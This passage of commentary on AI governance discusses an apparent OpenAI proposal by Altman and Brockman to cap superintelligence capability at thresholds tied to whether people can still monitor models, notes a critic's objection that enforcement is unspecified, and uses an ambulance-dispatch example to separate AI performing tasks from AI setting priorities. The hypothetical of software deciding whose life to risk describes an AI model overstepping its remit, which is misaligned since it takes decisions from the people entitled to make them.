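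On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

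Altman and Amodei agree on more than the argument suggests. Altman has also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and both men's companies sell agents that carry out long tasks without approval for every step. Cases that fall between performing a task and governing are harder to judge. Software that sends the nearest ambulance to each call performs a task, as long as people have decided which emergencies come first. If the software also set those priorities, it would be deciding whose life to put at risk, even if ambulances arrived sooner on average.
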